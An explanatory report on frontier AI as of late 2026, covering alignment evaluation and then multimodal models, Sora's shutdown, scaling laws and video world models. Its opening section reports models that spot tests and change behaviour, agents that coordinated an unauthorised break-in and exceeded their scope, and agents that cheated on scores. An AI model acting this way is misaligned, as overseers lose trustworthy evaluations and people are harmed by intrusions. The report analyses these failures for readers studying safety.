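Good results in alignment tests are becoming harder to trust because models increasingly recognise the tests. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. *Stated Values, Revealed Habits*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have also seen more capable models recognise tests more often.

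Recognizing a test can change what a model does. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites a METR experiment in which GPT-5 was more likely to refuse a task when planted labels suggested a test of dangerous cyber abilities. The model rarely mentioned the labels in its final output. A developer who saw only the refusals would overestimate how cautious the model was in ordinary use. OpenAI expects today's main methods of checking alignment, including reading a model's written reasoning, to become less informative as pretraining loss falls.

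Some agents have also gone far beyond their instructions. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in of 11–13 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

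Hundreds of agents working together on a break-in doesn't look like random failure on hard tasks. Models can evidently make inconsistent errors on exam questions and still misbehave persistently elsewhere.

Anthropic had this problem too. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* cites the company's account, also from July, of three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised.

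These incidents show that post-training had not made some of the most capable models dependable enough for the freedom developers gave them, although in September OpenAI found the problem in testing, before release. They don't show that larger models are more likely to break rules, since nobody has published a comparable rate for smaller ones.

### Strong models as alignment researchers

Capable models could help solve these problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to improve the behaviour of small models. They chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, and gave each to five agents working in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a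 score. It repeated this for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five benchmarks by multiplication, so a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. The agents could not see the test questions or train on answers from stronger models, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability. For each of the ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not worked on, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

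Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so agents can try far more ideas for the same money.

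In this study, the small models' behaviour improved without any increase in their size. Scale helped because larger models were better at doing the research. This supports the claim that frontier models are useful for safety, though an outside group with paid access to a strong model could do most of this work. Only a developer could have run the final experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought its scores for the ten faults close to those of the released model.

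The method depends on a trustworthy score. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. The cheating included attempts to imitate the benchmark or resubmit an unchanged method to get a luckier result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the greater danger is in research that nobody can score reliably, such as deciding whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe. People and agents could miss the same systematic error and become confident in a model that is not aligned. Test recognition adds to this danger because a training method might raise a frontier model's scores by making it better at spotting tests. That is much less likely with the small models in the experiment.

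### Better averages and worse failures

Most benchmarks report an average, but the most serious risks come from rare failures. Suppose a model fails badly in one task out of 10,000, compared with one in 1,000 for its predecessor. If people trust the new model with 100 times as many tasks, the number of failures still rises tenfold. Each failure can also do more damage when the model is more capable. For example, a model can't break into a company's systems, even if instructed to, unless it can find security flaws.

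Failures may also happen together. If 1,200 agents each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of misbehaving, there would be about an 11% chance that at least one would. But agents built on the same model share its faults, and those in the July attack could also influence one another.

Ordinary testing is poor at detecting failures this rare. A model that passed all 904 of Petrova and Burden's scenarios could still fail about once in 300 similar tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the result would hold only if the model behaved the same way outside testing.

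## Which developers work on which kinds of data, and why?

Every leading developer trains models on text, and most also work with images and speech. They differ more on video, 3D and scientific data, because working on these takes chips away from other work. Google DeepMind works on nearly every kind of data, while Anthropic concentrates on text and code. OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position in 2026, when it gave up its video product, Sora.

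### Who does what

The table covers public models as of early December 2026. "In" means a developer's general models accept that kind of data, and "out" means a general model, or a version of one, generates it. Each name refers to a separate specialist model, shown with its release year if the developer may have replaced it since.

| Developer | Text | Images | Sound | Video | 3D | Physical science | Biology |
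|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | in, out | in, out | in, out; Lyria (music) | in, out | Genie | WeatherNext 2, 2025 | AlphaFold 3, 2024; CellGemma, 2026 |
| OpenAI | in, out | in, out | in, out | Sora, ended 2026 | – | – | GPT-4b micro, 2025 |
| Anthropic | in, out | in | – | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | in, out | in; Emu, 2023 | AudioCraft, 2023 | Movie Gen, 2024; V-JEPA 2, 2025 | SAM 3D, 2025 | UMA, 2025 | ESM-2, 2022 |
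| xAI | in, out | in; Grok Imagine, 2025 | Grok Voice, 2025 | Grok Imagine, 2025 | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | in, out | in; MAI-Image-1, 2025 | in; MAI-Voice-1, 2025 | WHAM (games), 2025 | TRELLIS, 2024 | Aurora, 2025 | BioEmu, 2025 |
| NVIDIA | in, out | in; Sana, 2024 | Parakeet, 2024 | Cosmos, 2025 | Edify 3D, 2024 | FourCastNet, 2022 | La-Proteina, 2025 |
| ByteDance | in, out | in; Seedream, 2025 | Seed-TTS, 2024 | in; Seedance 2.0, 2026 | Seed3D, 2025 | BAMBOO, 2024 | Protenix, 2025 |

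Google's row is the most certain, because Google publishes a full list of the models it offers to programmers. The other rows are based on individual releases, so they may omit newer work. A dash means the developer has no well-known public model of that kind, though it may be working on one.

Most of the science models are very different from chatbots. WeatherNext, Aurora and FourCastNet forecast the weather, UMA and BAMBOO simulate atoms, and AlphaFold and Protenix predict the shapes of proteins and other molecules.

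Many more general-purpose models can take in a given kind of data than can produce it. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF files but returns only text, according to Google's *Gemini models*. One reason is cost. A model can answer a question about a 15-second video in a few sentences, but to make the video it has to produce 360 frames, at the usual 24 a second, and keep them consistent.

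### Why go beyond text?

Some developers want to sell pictures, speech and video. Nangia (2026) announced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that Google's newest video generator could make 15-second clips and cost 30% less than the last version. At $0.07 a second, a full-length clip costs about a dollar. An advertiser can turn a product photo into a video and then change the background or the product for different audiences (Mediasat, *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%*, 2026). Google has put the model into Google Ads and its Vids editor, so Google already has customers for it. Világgazdaság reports that Meta has begun selling Muse Charm, a $299 wearable with an AI assistant. A wearable assistant is much more useful if it can handle speech.

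Agents that operate computers need to read screens. When Anthropic introduced this ability in 2024, Claude received screenshots and replied with the position to click or the text to type. An AI model can operate many programs only through the screen, so even a company that doesn't sell generated images has a strong reason to train on images.

Robotics is the most ambitious reason for working on video. A robot has to predict what will happen when it pushes a cup, and people rarely write such things down, but videos often show them. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (September 2025) described video models that simulate the world as critical for training AI that deeply understands the physical world. Google DeepMind had announced a similar plan at the start of that year, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

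A good simulator could also supply training data that would be slow or dangerous to collect in the real world. For example, an agent can crash repeatedly in a simulation without hurting anyone. Transformer reports that the model behind Waymo's driverless cars has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones.

In science, developers aim to replace some experiments with predictions. *CellGemma* (Azizi and Barral, 2026) introduced a Google model that predicts how human cells respond to candidate treatments, so that cancer researchers can decide which to test first. Companies can also work on science with general models. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that a physicist had given one of OpenAI's general models a problem he had been working on for some time and got a solution 12 hours later.

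These motives reflect a disagreement about whether text is enough to reach human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will not get there through scale alone. He wants models that learn from sights and sounds and predict a compressed description of what comes next rather than every pixel. Brockman thinks the question is settled and that text models will lead to artificial general intelligence. Video is essential if LeCun is right, but only one of many products competing for chips if Brockman is.

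### Breadth and concentration

Google can work on many kinds of data partly because it has products that can use the resulting models. It runs a video site, an advertising business, a phone operating system and an office suite, and it designs many of its own chips. In October 2026 it listed separate models for transcription, live translation, speech, music, images, video and robots. Working on many kinds of data also protects Google if it is wrong about which kind matters most.

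Anthropic, by contrast, has chosen to have Claude read images but answer in text. If a user wants a diagram, Claude writes code that draws one. This suits Anthropic because it earns its money from programmers and businesses. It also lets the company use nearly all its chips and researchers to improve one line of models.

Brockman's account suggests that this focus helped. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models had the best results in programming competitions but had never seen the messy code that real companies write, and that OpenAI had fallen behind in handling it. OpenAI got serious about the problem around the middle of 2025, and he said it had since caught up. Anthropic had fewer other things to work on, though this doesn't prove that working on video made OpenAI lose its lead in coding. Google works on many kinds of data and still competes in text.

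### Why OpenAI gave up Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was ending Sora, less than six months after launching the app. A spokesperson told Information Age that the decision covered the consumer app and the API, through which other companies could use the model. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API.

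OpenAI's stated reason for shutting down Sora was computing capacity. Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?* quotes a company statement that referred to growing demand for compute and said the Sora researchers would continue to work on simulating the world, now for robotics. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "hard choices" about capacity, according to City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens*.

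Brockman gave the fullest explanation of why OpenAI dropped Sora. OpenAI's top two product priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and it didn't have enough compute even for those. Sora was also "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, so improving one did little for the other. OpenAI kept image generation, which was very popular in ChatGPT, and speech, because both run on the GPT design.

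La Tercera's *El abrupto final de Sora*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that by the end Sora cost about $1 million a day to run and had fewer than 500,000 users, down from a peak of a million. OpenAI has not confirmed these figures, which imply a cost of at least $2 per user per day. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes to serving its roughly one billion users, the average user costs about 7 cents a day, and a Sora user cost roughly 30 times as much.

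At $1 million a day, Sora would cost $365 million a year, less than 1% of the $50 billion. OpenAI could have afforded that, but the chips were harder to replace. *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (Jacobs, 2026) cites a Reuters source who said that Sora's growing demands had left other research teams with less capacity. According to Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and business products based on Spud, its next base model.

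Sora might have survived the same shortage had it been more successful. No Film School's *OpenAI to Say Goodbye to Sora* argues that it had never really caught on and that newer models, especially ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, seemed to have surpassed it. OpenAI also gave up a partnership with Disney, which had planned to invest $1 billion and license more than 200 characters, though Reuters' sources said the deal had never closed. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* notes that rivals xAI and Google kept working on video.

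OpenAI also soon changed its plan to use Sora's technology for robots. In November, it confirmed to Shao (2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*) that it had moved its robotics researchers into its main research group. The company said it had assumed at the start of the year that building on models such as Sora was the best route to robots, but that GPT-6 Astra and other general models had since proved able to control robots directly. OpenAI had said it worked on video both to build a product and as a path to robotics. Within eight months, it had dropped the product and come to doubt that video models were the best path to robotics.

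Sora may still return under another company. In October, PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was discussing access to the model with a film-tools startup whose founders include Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead. Neither side had confirmed a deal. Such a deal would make sense if OpenAI still thinks the technology is valuable but doesn't want to use its own chips and staff on it.

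### One model, tools or separate products

A company that offers text, pictures and video may train a single model on all three. It may instead have a general model that calls specialist models as tools, for instance by writing a description and sending it to an image generator. Or it may run separate product lines that have little in common beyond their owner and chip supply.

Users often can't tell whether a chatbot's main model makes images itself or passes the request to another model. In 2023, ChatGPT made pictures by writing a prompt for a separate model, DALL·E 3. Since 2025, a GPT model has generated them itself, but the user still types a request and gets a picture.

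How much a developer gains from scaling depends on how it divides the work among models. With a single model, one larger training run can improve performance on every kind of data, if the different kinds help each other or at least don't interfere. When a general model calls a tool such as a weather model, a better general model will use the tool more skilfully, but it can't make the tool's forecasts more accurate. Separate product lines each need their own training runs, which was Brockman's objection to Sora.

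| Kind of data | Most common arrangement |
|---|---|
| Text | One general model |
| Images | The general model reads them; most developers generate them with a separate model, but Google and OpenAI use versions of the general one |
| Sound | Speech is moving into the general model; music stays separate |
| Video | Some general models read it; separate models usually generate it |
| 3D | Separate models |
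| Physical science | Separate models, which a general model can call as tools |
| Biology | Separate models, some of which started as general ones |

Google is moving towards a single line of models, Gemini. It has shut down its separate image generator, Imagen 4, and told programmers to replace its separate video generator, Veo 3.1, with Gemini Omni Flash before 22 October 2026. The image model it sells as Nano Banana 2 has the technical name gemini-3.1-flash-image. But a shared name doesn't prove that two models share parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page also still lists music, interactive worlds and robotics under "Specialized models".

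In biology, the line between general and specialist models is less clear. Google and OpenAI have both taken models that had already learned from text and trained them further on biological data. Google built CellGemma on Gemma 4, a general model that anyone can download, and OpenAI made GPT-4b micro, which redesigns proteins, from a small version of GPT-4o. Anthropic has no biology model of its own. Instead, in 2025 it connected Claude to scientific databases and laboratory software so that biologists can use it to run analyses.

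Robotics may be starting to shift from specialised models towards general ones. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) cites an NVIDIA study in which an agent based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8% of simulated object-handling tasks, compared with 51% for the best specialised robot model on the same ranking. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that large language models are slow and run on distant servers, so a real robot that relies on one needs a constant connection. He still sees a place for small specialist models on the robot's own computer. A robot could then use a general model to decide what to do and a fast local one to control its movements. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs a robotics startup, says such companies also have an advantage because their machines already work in factories and collect data there that the AI laboratories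 don't have.

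## How does one model learn from text, images, sound and video?

A transformer can learn from anything a developer can turn into a sequence of tokens, so a single model can handle text, images, sound and video. Its loss on mixed data falls as compute increases, about as predictably as loss on text. Training on text makes a model better with images, but training on images and video has so far done little to improve its work with text, except on questions about space and position.

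### From pixels and sound waves to tokens

A transformer's embedding table turns each text token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers have two main ways to make similar lists from images.

The simpler way is to cut the image into patches. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 patches of 14 by 14. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each patch consists of 588 numbers. One layer of the network multiplies these by learned weights to get a list as long as a text embedding, and the transformer then handles the patch like any other token. The list is called a continuous embedding because its values can vary smoothly instead of coming from a fixed table.

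The other way uses a learned codebook, which works like a vocabulary for pictures. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, used one with 8,192 entries. A 256-by-256-pixel image has 196,608 colour values. An encoder network condenses each 8-by-8-pixel square into a list of numbers and replaces that list with the nearest codebook entry, which leaves 1,024 tokens. A decoder network turns these back into an approximate picture. Each token holds 13 bits, while the original square holds 1,536, so the process loses fine detail. In return, the model can write an image the way it writes a sentence, by choosing one entry after another.

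Sound can go through the same process. Aghajanyan and colleagues started with speech recorded at 16,000 measurements a second. A network trained to fill in hidden stretches of speech condensed each second into 50 lists of numbers. Each list then became one of 2,000 codebook entries, so one token replaced 320 measurements.

### What an hour of video costs

A video is a series of images with a soundtrack, and a model usually processes only a small part of it. Google's Gemini models take one frame per second by default. Google's *Media resolution* lists 70 tokens per frame for Gemini 3 and 4, or 280 at high resolution, plus 25 tokens per second for sound.

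| One hour, as read by the model | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only, at 150 spoken words a minute | 3 | 12,000 |
| Sound only | 25 | 90,000 |
| Video and sound, default | 95 | 342,000 |
| Video and sound, high resolution | 305 | 1.1 million |

The often-quoted rate of 300 tokens per second of video, or 1.1 million an hour, now applies only at high resolution. It was the normal rate in older Google documentation quoted in *How does Gemini process videos?*. Google's *Video understanding* gives slightly different token counts for frames and sound, but its totals are also roughly 100 tokens a second by default and 300 at high resolution.

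One frame a second is enough for a lecture but can miss the decisive moment in a tennis match. Reading all 24 frames a second at the default resolution would take about 6 million tokens per hour of video, six times what a model with a 1-million-token limit can hold. Some newer Gemini models can instead search the video, reading the transcript and loading only the parts they need. Google says this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos.

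### Attaching an encoder or training on everything

Many developers add vision to a language model they have already trained. They use a small extra layer to connect the model to a vision encoder, a separate network that has learned to summarise images, and then continue training on images with text. This is called late fusion. In early fusion, image patches go straight into the transformer, which usually learns from images and text together from the start.

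Late fusion lets a developer reuse expensive models, but its two parts were trained on different data for different purposes. Shukor and colleagues, from Apple and Sorbonne University, trained 457 models from scratch to find out whether late fusion has any other advantage. They compared early fusion, late fusion, and early fusion with a mixture of experts. They varied the model size (0.3 to 4 billion active parameters), the amount of data (250 million to 600 billion tokens), and the proportions of captioned images, documents that mix text with images, and plain text. All the models accepted images as input but produced only text.

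Loss followed the same kind of formula as in the Chinchilla study. The table gives the exponent c in L ∝ C^c, where L is the lowest loss achievable with compute C.

| Model and test data | Exponent c | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, plain text | −0.042 | 9% |
| Early fusion, mixed documents | −0.046 | 10% |
| Early fusion, image captions | −0.061 | 13% |
| Early fusion, average | −0.049 | 11% |
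| Late fusion, average | −0.049 | 11% |
| Early fusion with experts, average | −0.047 | 10% |

Early and late fusion improved at the same rate and reached about the same loss for the same compute. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, trained faster and used less memory. The mixture of experts improved at a similar rate but had a lower loss throughout. After further training on visual questions, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.8% with late fusion, 47.6% with early fusion, and 48.2% with early fusion and a mixture of experts. The fitted formula predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model, larger than any used in the fit, to within about 0.6%.

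A developer that already has a good language model doesn't have to pay to train it again. Shukor and colleagues started some training runs from a language model that had already been trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. A model trained from scratch caught up with these runs on captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and mixed documents. Late fusion can therefore be a sensible shortcut for such a developer, even if it has no lasting advantage.

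Pretraining a vision encoder may also help less than it seems to. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), encoders that had been pretrained for longer classified photographs better. But after each was joined to a language model and given the same further training, the one with the least pretraining answered questions about images best, and an encoder with no pretraining did about as well.

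### Two ways to generate an image

With a codebook, a model can generate an image by next-token prediction. It picks one entry at a time until it has filled the grid. Developers can use the same loss and much of the same software as for text. For video, they add frames to the sequence.

Diffusion starts with random noise and turns the whole image into a picture over a series of steps. It can use continuous embeddings, so it doesn't need a codebook. In training, the developer mixes a real image with noise and teaches the model to predict the direction from the noise to the image. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, used a version called flow matching:

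z = (1 − t) × ε + t × z₀

Here z₀ is a value from the real image, ε is random noise, and t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all image). The model receives z and t and predicts z₀ − ε, and its loss is the squared error. If the image value is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, then at t = 0.25, z is −0.1 and the correct prediction is 1.2. To generate an image, the program starts from noise and takes 25 steps, each 1/25 of the model's current prediction. In this example, the steps take the value from −0.4 to 0.8. With a real image, the early predictions are vague because the same noise could lead to many different pictures, and they become more specific as the picture takes shape.

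For an image of 1,024 tokens, next-token prediction takes 1,024 steps, one after another. Diffusion takes 25 steps, but each one recalculates the whole image, so it needs about 25 times as much arithmetic. Diffusion can still be faster, because chips are much more efficient when they process many tokens at once.

Some models combine the two methods. Tong and colleagues, from Meta and New York University, trained a single transformer to predict text token by token and images by diffusion, with the image loss weighted three times as heavily as the text loss. Each text token could use information only from what came before it, while the patches of an image could also use information from one another. Such a model can read a request, generate an image and then continue writing about it. The researchers didn't train a next-token image generator for comparison, so their results don't show which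 method is better.

Tong and colleagues found that one encoder could serve for both reading images and drawing them. Many developers had used two because they assumed that drawing needs an encoder designed to reproduce pixels. When the researchers replaced that kind with SigLIP 2, an encoder trained to relate images to text, the model's score for following detailed image prompts rose from 0.47 to 0.57. The model did worse with both encoders than with SigLIP 2 alone. Encoders like SigLIP 2 can still be worse at reproducing fine detail.

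### Images need more data

For text, the Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow about equally as compute increases. If the best model size grows as C^a, where C is training compute, this means a is about 0.5. A higher a means putting more of the compute into model size. Studies of models trained on text and images together report different values of a. The table includes results from *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), by Wu, Wu and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

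| Study | a for text | a for image data |
|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, standard models | 0.53 | 0.52 (captions) |
| Wu and colleagues, mixture of experts | about 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| Tong and colleagues, standard models | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Only Tong and colleagues found a large difference between text and images, probably because their models had to generate images, while those of Shukor and colleagues only had to write about them. Tong and colleagues estimate that, with ten times the compute, a model should be 3.0 times as large and train on 3.4 times the data for text. For images, it should be 2.3 times as large and train on 4.3 times the data, so a single model can't be the best size for both.

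Tong and colleagues calculate that if a developer scaled a standard model from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the ideal amount of image data would grow 51 times more than the ideal amount of text. This extrapolates far beyond their experiments, which used around 10²¹ FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of Chinchilla's training compute. A mixture of experts halves the difference between the scaling exponents for image and text data, since it can keep many parameters for text without using them on every image patch. In their experiments, most experts came to specialise in text, although the researchers had not specified that division.

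### Competition and synergy

If one model has to learn two kinds of data, they may interfere with each other or help each other. Aghajanyan and colleagues were the first to put both effects into a scaling law, using more than 250 experiments on text, code, images, speech, molecules and combinations of these. Their formula for a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data is

L = average of the two separate losses − S + A/N^α + B/D^β

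S is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms measure interference, which shrinks as the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D increase. While interference is larger than S, the two kinds of data compete, and two separate models would do better. Once S is larger, there is synergy, and a single model trained on both does better.

The formula predicted that a model trained on both speech and text would need the least computation to beat separate models at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it beat the separate models, as predicted. Smaller models tended to learn one kind of data at a time. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, progress on speech stopped for about 15,000 training steps while the model continued to improve on text.

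The formula has a single S for each pair of data types, so it can't show whether text helps the model learn from images or images help it learn from text. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) uses a separate number for each direction. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that several studies can't isolate the benefit of pairing an image with its description, because they add plain text to a collection of captioned images, which reduces the captioned share but also increases the total amount of data.

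### Do images and video improve text and reasoning?

Adding images and video to the same amount of training text doesn't noticeably change how well a model handles text in general. If the developer has a fixed amount of compute, adding them probably makes the model slightly worse at text.

Wu and colleagues measured both. They trained models on up to 250 billion text tokens, either alone or with 10%, 20% or 30% as many tokens from images with text. Models trained on the same number of text tokens had similar average scores on 16 text benchmarks. Using fitted curves, they estimated that the three mixtures would need 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% more compute, respectively, to match the text loss of a text-only model.

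The images helped with text, but they saved less than they cost. Suppose a text-only run costs $100 million. With the 30% mixture, the developer would reach the same text loss for about $117 million, spending $90 million on text and $27 million on images. The images save $10 million of text training, so they add $17 million to the total. That may be worth it to a developer who wants a model that can interpret images, but one who only wants better text performance should spend the extra money on text training.

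The results from Tong and colleagues are slightly more favourable. They compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with others trained on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without captions slightly improved the prediction of ordinary web text, while adding captioned images made it slightly worse. They think this is because captions are worded differently from most other text. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every mixture did a little worse than text alone. The mixed models were trained on twice as many tokens, so this comparison doesn't show whether video was a good use of compute.

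Their comparison at equal compute had mixed results. At 10²¹ FLOP, the combined model had a lower perplexity on web text than a text-only model (13.3 compared with 13.6). With a mixture of experts, the text-only model had the lower perplexity (12.0 compared with 12.3). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so both gaps are about 0.02 in loss. By the exponents above, 17% more compute would lower the loss by about the same amount, so differences this small and in opposite directions can't rule out the penalty that Wu and colleagues estimated.

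Spatial reasoning is the clearest exception. Wu and colleagues found that models trained with images were better at spatial puzzles written entirely in text. *More Than Seeing* (2026) tested the effect of visual content in controlled experiments and found the most lasting gains in locating things, navigating and planning sequences of moves. Gains in geometry and physical common sense were less consistent, and general language performance hardly changed.

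Training on text improves a model's work with images much more than training on images improves its work with text. When Tong and colleagues added text to a fixed amount of visual data, the model generated better images at every mixture size they tried. They also compared models trained on 100 billion tokens of questions about images with models trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of either text, captioned images or video. All three mixtures led to better answers. Because the total amount of data was equal, the advantage came from variety.

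Reasoning learned from text also carries over to images and sound. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the French developer Mistral applied text-only reinforcement learning to models that could already process images. Their score on MMMU-Pro-Vision, a test in which the question is part of the image, rose by 12% to 52.1%. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), text-only training raised all nine of a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on reasoning about video and sound, and took less compute than training directly on video and sound. But the model became worse at perceiving what was in the video and sound, so it needed some audio-visual training afterwards.

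There is less evidence that practice in visual reasoning improves reasoning in text. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on problems with diagrams brought only modest gains in both reading diagrams and reasoning when the model had not already been trained to reason in text. When it had, the gains were mostly in reading diagrams. A developer who wants a better reasoner will therefore usually get more from training on text, but a model that has to read charts or follow video needs training on those too.

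### Do different models learn the same thing?

Text and images often describe the same world, so models trained on either might learn similar things about it. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, and that the similarity increases as models get larger. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. A representation is the list of numbers a network produces internally for an input. According to the hypothesis, the representations of all sufficiently good models approach the same statistical picture of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends this claim to human brains.

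The numbers from two models aren't directly comparable, so researchers compare which things each model treats as similar. They give a vision model 1,024 images and a language model the matching captions. For each image and its caption, they find the k most similar images and the k most similar captions, then count how many of these neighbours match. If k is 10, two unrelated models would agree on about 1% of neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues found that agreement increased as language models got stronger.

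Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this test detects only broad similarities. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may simply be the other dogs. A set of a million images contains thousands of dogs, so the models have to agree on which ones are most alike. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement collapses in larger sets unless k grows in proportion, from 10 to about 10,000 in this example. They also found that, among recent models, agreement no longer rises with language-model strength.

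Larger models may seem more alike partly because their size makes chance correlations more likely. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites a follow-up study, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), as evidence for this. Agreement between vision and language models also depends on which images are used. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measured how much vision models agreed with one another about each image, and selecting images by that measure could raise or lower their agreement with language models.

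The evidence supports a weaker claim, that models trained on different data learn the same broad categories. This would help explain why a small connecting layer is often enough to join a vision encoder to a language model. If the models also learned all the same details, a developer's choice of data would hardly matter, and adding images should not improve a model's answers to spatial puzzles written in text.

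## Do video and 3D models learn how the physical world behaves?

Video models learn how things usually move. They are much worse at predicting how motion should change when gravity, friction or speed changes, and a robot needs that kind of prediction to choose between actions. Newer models can do far more with images than older ones, but in tests from 2026 even the best got some simple situations wrong, including a falling ball.

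### Three ways to generate a scene

A video generator, such as Google's Veo, predicts a whole clip from a text description, an opening image or both. Developers train it on very large collections of online video. Most generators use diffusion on all the frames together, so each frame can draw on those before and after it. This keeps a face or a car looking the same throughout the clip. However, the computation required rises steeply with length, which is one reason clips last seconds rather than minutes.

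An interactive world model has to generate video one frame at a time, because the user's next action can't be known in advance. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 predicted each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025). It generated 24 frames a second. The first Genie learned from video alone, with no record of which buttons players had pressed, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026). It learned a small set of codes for the changes between one frame and the next, and users could then choose among those codes as if pressing buttons.

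These worlds run without a game engine, as a researcher explains in Google's *Ask a Techspert*. If a ball rolls away when a user bumps into it, that is only because the model predicted frames in which it rolls. The world stays consistent only as far as the model can use what it has already shown. Genie 3 looked back over up to a minute of earlier frames, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*.

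Google DeepMind introduced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Google had said that Genie 3's worlds lasted "multiple minutes", though, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Genie 4 also generates sound, and a Gemini language model plans the steps of a scene and checks frames as they appear. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* notes that details can still drift in longer simulations.

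The third kind of model outputs explicit 3D geometry. An ordinary graphics program then draws every view from the same geometry, so a chair can't change while the user looks away. Marble, from World Labs, turns text, photographs or video into a scene made of millions of small coloured blobs, each with a fixed position. Meta's SAM 3D predicts the full shape of an object from a single photograph, including the side the camera didn't see. Meta trained it first on artificial scenes and then on real photographs, for which people picked the best of several candidate shapes.

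But geometry doesn't specify how heavy the chair is or what happens when someone pushes it. A developer has to add masses and friction and run a physics engine. Marble and SAM 3D are therefore useful for building simulations but provide little evidence about whether models can learn physics. They are still valuable, and AMD recently bought World Labs, the developer of Marble, for $8.2 billion, The Indian Express reports.

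### What Veo 3 could do without special training

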